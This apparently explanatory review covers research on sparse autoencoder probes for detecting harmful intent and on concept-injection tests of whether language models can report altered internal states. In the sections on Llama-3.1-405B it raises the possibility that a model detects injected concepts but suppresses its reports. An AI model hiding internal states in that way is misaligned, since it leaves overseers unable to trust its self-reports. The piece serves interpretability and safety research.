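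Smith and colleagues suspected that the published autoencoders lacked features specific to chat because they were trained on ordinary text, not on the model's replies in conversations. Fine-tuning on chat data closed only about half the gap, and retraining from scratch did no better. Other variations in training made no measurable difference, though the researchers note that their setup may have been too noisy to show one.

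Limiting the probe to a few features doesn't fully explain the gap either. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's whole reconstruction of the activations scored 0.048 below the dense probe on unfamiliar prompts, but only 0.002 below it on held-out prompts of the original kind. The reconstruction had therefore lost some of the information that mattered for unfamiliar prompts. After chat training, the shortfall on these prompts was still 0.039.

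The design favoured the dense probe in one respect, because the researchers had used the autoencoder to help clean the data before comparing the two. While inspecting the autoencoder's features, they noticed that a feature for question marks separated the two classes, since only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the comparison.

Four explanations remained:

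- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would not help.
- The autoencoder may have learned the right concepts in a distorted form.
- Its dictionary may lack some of the necessary directions.
- It may represent accidental patterns as cleanly as the real signal, so a sparse probe has no reason to prefer the signal.

The loss in the reconstruction is evidence for missing directions, but it doesn't rule out the other explanations. Smith and colleagues guess that several of the explanations apply.

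### More datasets and stronger baselines

A single task with plenty of training data may not reveal an advantage. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no datasets and made the conditions harder in several ways. For each dataset, they picked whichever of five standard methods did best on validation data and recorded its test score. Then they repeated the procedure with autoencoder probes as additional options. If autoencoders offered something the standard methods lacked, the second score would be higher.

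This procedure imitates a practitioner who has to choose a method before seeing the test results. It also prevents autoencoder probes from scoring best simply because the researchers tried many of them. With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the procedure chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly.

| Rival explanation for the missing advantage | Test | Result |
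|---|---|---|
| The autoencoder learned from unsuitable data | Smith and colleagues trained it on chat data | About half the gap closed |
| Standard probes had ample data | Kantamneni and colleagues used 2 to 1,024 examples | No average gain |
| The classes were balanced | They varied the positive share from 5 to 95 percent | No average gain |
| The labels were clean | They flipped up to half of the training labels | No average gain |
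| Training and test data were alike | They changed the language or style in eight datasets | Autoencoder probes often did worse |
| The autoencoders were outdated | They compared eight designs | A slight upward trend, not significant |

Validation data can't show which method will do best when labels are noisy or the language or style changes. For those tests, Kantamneni and colleagues compared a single autoencoder probe with logistic regression. In the tests with scarce or unbalanced data, the selection procedure chose autoencoder probes for up to 40 datasets, so the null result isn't due to the procedure never choosing them.

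In one failure, a feature looked like it represented living rooms but depended heavily on the English words. The dataset labeled sentences by whether they contained the phrase "living room". The feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

Kantamneni and colleagues also checked whether irrelevant features caused the drop in AUC when the data changed. They had a language model rank eight features by relevance on each of three datasets, and kept only the highest-ranked ones. On two datasets, using the top feature alone raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the drop. They concluded that the third task required all eight features.

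Wrong test labels could also have hidden an advantage. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the majority verdict of three language models differed from 25 percent of the labels. On those disputed sentences, a single autoencoder feature did considerably better than the standard probe. Yet the two had about the same accuracy on the whole test set when scored against the majority verdicts, so the feature must have done worse than the probe on the undisputed sentences.

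Earlier work at Anthropic, which recorded each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, had found a small advantage for autoencoder probes. Kantamneni and colleagues had read only the last token. When they also used the highest activation across the prompt, the share of datasets on which autoencoder probes won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. The share dropped to 8.7 percent when they gave the standard method a better way to combine tokens, using an attention-style probe that learns which tokens to weight.

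As with other rescue attempts, the apparent success depended on an inadequate control. However, the drop is not very precise. All three percentages fit whole numbers of wins out of 46 datasets (1, 9 and 4), so the drop may reflect a change in only about five datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that more tuning might still produce a winning autoencoder probe, but they argue that baselines deserve equal effort.

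*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same project, describes early gains that repeatedly disappeared when the researchers found a strong baseline. They had wanted autoencoders to do better than the baselines, which makes the null result more credible because they had good reason to look for faults that might be hiding an advantage.

### Would perfect features have helped?

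Neither study had a positive control in which an autoencoder was known to have found the right features. Marks, who had used autoencoders to remove bias from a classifier, raised a related objection in reply to the DeepMind post. He expects that sparse probes might not generalise much better even if the autoencoder decomposed the activations perfectly. On this view, the experiments test whether classifiers work better when they rely on a few understandable concepts, and they provide little evidence about the quality of autoencoders.

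Nanda, who contributed to both studies, replied that he would have been content with a close second place. He thinks a large gap suggests that the autoencoder failed to find the right concepts, or that harmful intent isn't a single concept for the model. He also said that he changed his mind not only because of the probing result, but also because of failures on other tasks and known defects in the features.

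*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* provides separate evidence of those defects, using artificial data with known true features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of those features, even though their reconstructions explained about 71 percent of the variance. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations fairly well without finding the features that generated them.

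The same artificial data could supply the missing positive control. Researchers could train a sparse probe on the true features and compare it with a dense probe after changing the distribution. If the sparse probe did better, its failure in real models would suggest that the autoencoders were poor. If it didn't, Marks's objection would hold and better autoencoders would be unlikely to help with this task. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest a similar study with models trained on board games, where researchers know the relevant features.

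### Reasoning features and the search for unknown concepts

A feature that separates two kinds of text may not represent the concept in its label. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, tested this on supposed reasoning features. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best distinguished written reasoning from ordinary text. They then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated each feature into ordinary text. Between 45 and 90 percent of the features responded.

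That range includes small effects. Each feature was also classified by the strongest result from several ways of inserting words, which makes it more likely that a chance effect was counted. Counting only medium and large effects lowers the range to 29–75 percent in the 14 main combinations. Many of the features still respond to vocabulary, but the headline figure probably overstates how many do so strongly.

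Ma and colleagues then examined 248 of the features that inserted words had not activated. In up to ten rounds per feature, the language model Gemini 3 Pro wrote ordinary text designed to activate the feature and paraphrases of reasoning designed not to activate it. None of the 248 met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

The result of zero out of 248 is less conclusive because the main experiments include no feature that ought to pass. Given ten rounds, a capable adversary might find counterexamples even for features that researchers trust. Testing a well-understood feature, such as one for a particular programming language, would show whether the procedure can produce a positive result.

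The steering results are harder to interpret. Ma and colleagues call the changes minimal in their abstract, but strengthening one feature cut accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 37.9 to 13.6 percent. They did not compare this with steering along a random direction of the same size, so the drop may reflect general damage to the model. They limit their conclusion to single features chosen by this kind of contrast and leave open whether models spread reasoning over many features.

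Peng, Movva and colleagues defend a different use for autoencoders, arguing in *Position* that they are best at discovering unknown concepts and may be less effective for acting on known ones. This would explain why autoencoders disappointed as probes for harmful intent but helped Smith and colleagues find the question marks in their data. Marks also sees promise in letting people choose which features to include in a probe based on their understanding of those features. Kantamneni and colleagues tried a small version of this in their ranking experiment, with a language model in place of the person.

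Researchers proposed the distinction between known and unknown concepts after the results it reconciles, so they need to test it on new tasks that they have classified in advance. Studies that use autoencoders for discovery also need baselines. In a dataset of human and AI writing, an autoencoder feature revealed that AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop, but Kantamneni and colleagues could find this flaw in the dataset with logistic regression too. Marks acknowledges that ordinary semantic search worked well in an auditing exercise where autoencoders had seemed valuable.

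### Can a model report an injected concept?

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, introduced concept injection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). The researcher steers the model with a vector for a concept, typically the model's activations on that concept minus its average activations on unrelated words. The researcher also tells the model that researchers can inject thoughts, and asks whether it detects one and, if so, what the thought is about. In one reply after an injection of "secrecy", the model mentioned something related to concealment or privacy.

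A trial counted as a success only if the reply was coherent, immediately claimed to detect an injection and named the right concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent of trials at the best combination of layer and strength. In 100 control trials without an injection, Anthropic's production models never claimed to detect one.

A 2026 replication with the open-weight model Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had no successes in 400 trials and no false positives in 80 control trials. The main experiment injected vectors at layer 84 of 126. It ran 20 trials for each of the 20 combinations of two concepts ("love" and text in all capitals), five strengths and two versions of the prompt.

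How much this rules out depends on which cells could have worked:

| Trials that could have succeeded | Number | Chance of no successes if the true rate is 20% | Chance if it is 5% | Highest rate compatible with the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cell | 20 | 1% | 36% | 14% |
| One concept at one strength | 40 | 0.01% | 13% | 7% |
| One strength, both concepts | 80 | Near zero | 2% | 4% |
| Every cell | 400 | Near zero | Near zero | 0.7% |

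The last column uses the exact calculation behind the rule of three, with 95 percent confidence. The figure of 0.7 percent applies only if the success rate was the same in every cell, which is implausible. Weak injections left the text coherent but without the concept, while strong ones made the model name the concept in nonsensical text. The two curves crossed at a strength of about 11 for capitals and at a lower strength for "love". Only the cells near each crossing had a realistic chance of success, so the first two rows are the most relevant.

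The replication then covered more strengths around the suspected crossing and three other layers (70, 90 and 100), still without success. These results make a rate like Claude Opus's unlikely in any of the tested cells. They are weaker evidence against a rate of 5 percent in a narrow range of strengths.

Testing only two concepts adds an uncertainty that more trials can't remove. Suppose a 20 percent success rate came from one concept in five working every time and the others never working. Two concepts chosen at random would then both fail 64 percent of the time, whether the experiment ran 20 trials or 2,000. Both concepts had worked on Claude, but they may be difficult for Llama.

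Besides the choice of concepts, the author named three other possible causes. Because of cost, the author had to use quantised weights, which store each number in 8 bits and may distort the activations. The injection code may also have differed slightly from Anthropic's. Finally, Llama may detect injections internally but suppress the report. Strong injections did make the model name the concept, so the code had some effect, but it could still have used the wrong positions or scale.

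### The same model at earlier layers

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found a positive result with the same 405-billion-parameter model. They tested 821 concepts at eight layers and concentrated on four strengths. Among coherent replies, the share that claimed a detection ranged from 4.3 percent at layer 70 to 31.7 percent at layer 30. The share that also named the right concept ranged from 0.7 percent at layer 80 to 12.9 percent at layer 30. None of 50 control trials produced a false positive.

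The replication used layers between 70 and 100, close to where Lederman and Mahowald had their worst results. If the success rate at layer 84 was 0.7 percent, 400 trials would produce no successes about 6 percent of the time. If it was 12.9 percent, as at layer 30, even 80 trials would almost certainly produce at least one. The choice of layer is therefore a serious rival explanation, even though the replication tried four layers.

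The rates are not directly comparable, because Lederman and Mahowald left incoherent replies out of the total while the replication counted them as failures. If 40 percent of replies were coherent and 12.9 percent of those named the concept, the rate over all trials would be about 5 percent. Lederman and Mahowald kept any strength at which at least 5 percent of replies were coherent at every layer, so they may have excluded most of the trials at some settings. The replication's criterion was also stricter because it required an immediate claim of detection.

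A second difficulty is that a model may name the concept without detecting anything, because injecting the vector for "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely in any reply, much as ordinary steering does. When Qwen3-235B, the other model in the study, claimed a detection but named the wrong concept, it named "apple" 74.8 percent of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3 percent. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models can detect that something unusual has happened without identifying what it is.

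Changing Qwen's earlier reply in the prompt from "Ok" to the name of the injected concept raised its rate of correct naming at layer 35 from 6.1 to 23.8 percent, but detection improved by at most 11.4 points at any layer. A strict criterion that requires detection, naming and coherent text in the same reply could therefore miss a real but limited ability to detect injections.

### When an injection makes "yes" more likely

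Even a model's claim to detect an injected concept may have a simpler cause. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. They subtracted the score of "no" from the score of "yes", then corrected for the model's usual preference for "no". By this measure, the model appeared to detect the strongest injections at the first layer 97.3 percent of the time.

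They then made the same injections while asking questions whose answer is obviously no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. For the strongest injections at the first layer, the shift towards "yes" was 3.22 on these questions and 3.19 on the detection question. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 and an average difference of −0.01, so the apparent detection was a general shift towards "yes".

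The adjustment also made the result look more impressive than the model's actual replies were. Without an injection, the model favoured "no" by 3.96, so an average shift of 3.19 would still leave "no" ahead.

In the larger models, Lederman and Mahowald found little sign of such a general shift. The models did not answer "yes" much more often to simple factual questions whose correct answer was no. Questions that resembled the detection prompt drew more false answers. At one promising setting, Qwen claimed to feel it had hands in 29 percent of coherent replies and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3 percent. At many layers, it was also as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself.

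They therefore concentrated on layers and strengths where claims about another model were rare. At those settings, the detection question still produced more "yes" answers than any control question. Choosing settings this way biases the comparison with the question about another model in favour of detection, but the questions about hands and the cow provide a separate check. The evidence for detection in these models still holds, though it depends heavily on the prompt and the layer.

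A task with no yes-or-no answer avoids the problem. Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked Llama-3.1-8B which sentence it was. The model answered correctly up to 88 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. When two sentences had injections of different strengths, it identified the stronger one up to 83 percent of the time. Both abilities were strongest in the first few layers and fell to chance in later layers.

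These figures come from the best of many settings, but neither luck nor a general shift towards "yes" can explain a jump from 10 to 88 percent over 500 predictions. However, injecting at one of the first layers is similar to changing the input, so the model may be detecting an odd sentence rather than a change in its own processing.

### An equivalence test with a stuck answer

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to show that an effect is absent. The study altered the activations of eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, asked the models whether anything had changed, and paired each trial with a sham trial in which nothing was altered. Over 11,216 pairs, the models' answers distinguished real changes from shams with an AUC of 0.5007. An equivalence test put the advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points.

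The study included the controls that earlier null results had lacked. A model fine-tuned to report such changes correctly classified all 100 real trials and all 100 shams, using directions absent from its training, which showed that the scoring method could identify correct reports. Linear probes detected the change from the activations with 95.8 percent accuracy in one model and 75.0 percent in another, so the information was present in the activations.

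For at least one model, the very narrow bound is weaker evidence than it appears. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer on every trial that Ferrara could score. A constant answer always has an AUC of exactly 0.5, and its lack of variation makes the estimate look precise. The model's stated confidence did vary, and it distinguished real changes from shams with an AUC of 0.647. The null result therefore applies to the model's yes-or-no answers but not to its stated confidence.

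If strong interventions often break the output, dropping pairs with unscorable replies leaves mostly weak interventions in the analysis. One part of Ferrara's study tested whether models would mention a change without being asked, but no complete pair remained, so he drew no conclusion. Counting unscorable replies separately for real and sham trials would show whether the losses were uneven. The study tested only models of up to 15 billion parameters, so its bound doesn't cover Llama-3.1-405B.

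### Tests that could separate the remaining explanations

The 405-billion-parameter model may suppress its reports. Lederman and Mahowald used the logit lens to track the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" through the layers on trials where the final answer was no. In the middle layers, this ratio was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, and it dropped in later layers. On ordinary questions with the answer no, injection lowered the ratio, so a general shift towards "yes" doesn't explain the rise.

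*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), by Macar, Yang and colleagues, also concludes that standard prompts don't bring out everything models can do. It cites work by Rivera and Africa that used light fine-tuning to raise detection to as much as 95.5 percent on new concepts, with no false positives. But fine-tuning might create the ability as well as reveal it. In a summary of the paper, Macar reports that open-weight models without post-training lack the ability, while post-trained ones detect injections at modest rates.

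The most useful next experiment would rerun the replication at layer 30 with its original code and 8-bit weights, testing each of Lindsey's 50 concepts twice at every strength. If trials were independent, 100 trials at a given strength would miss a 5 percent success rate less than 1 percent of the time. Even if 5 percent of the concepts worked every time and the rest never did, the experiment would miss the effect only about 8 percent of the time.

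Success at layer 30 would show that neither quantisation nor the injection code was preventing all reports. Running the 50 concepts at layer 84, and the original two at layer 30, would then show whether the layer or the choice of concepts had caused the null result. If layer 30 also failed, the next test would be to run Lederman and Mahowald's code on the same 8-bit weights. If that succeeded, the original injection code would be the likely cause, and if it failed, a run at full precision would be justified.

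In every run, the researchers should record detection and naming separately, include incoherent replies in the total, and ask the control questions about another model and about having hands. To test for suppression, they could identify directions that seem to suppress a "yes" on one set of concepts, then remove those directions when testing another set. If suppression is occurring, correct reports should become more common while false positives stay rare, and removing random directions should not have the same effect.

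Another explanation, favoured in the replication, is that something in Anthropic's post-training gives Claude the ability. Lederman and Mahowald's result makes this less likely for detection in general, but Claude's higher success rate could still depend on its training. Testing that requires running the same controls on Claude models with different post-training, and only Anthropic has access to their weights.
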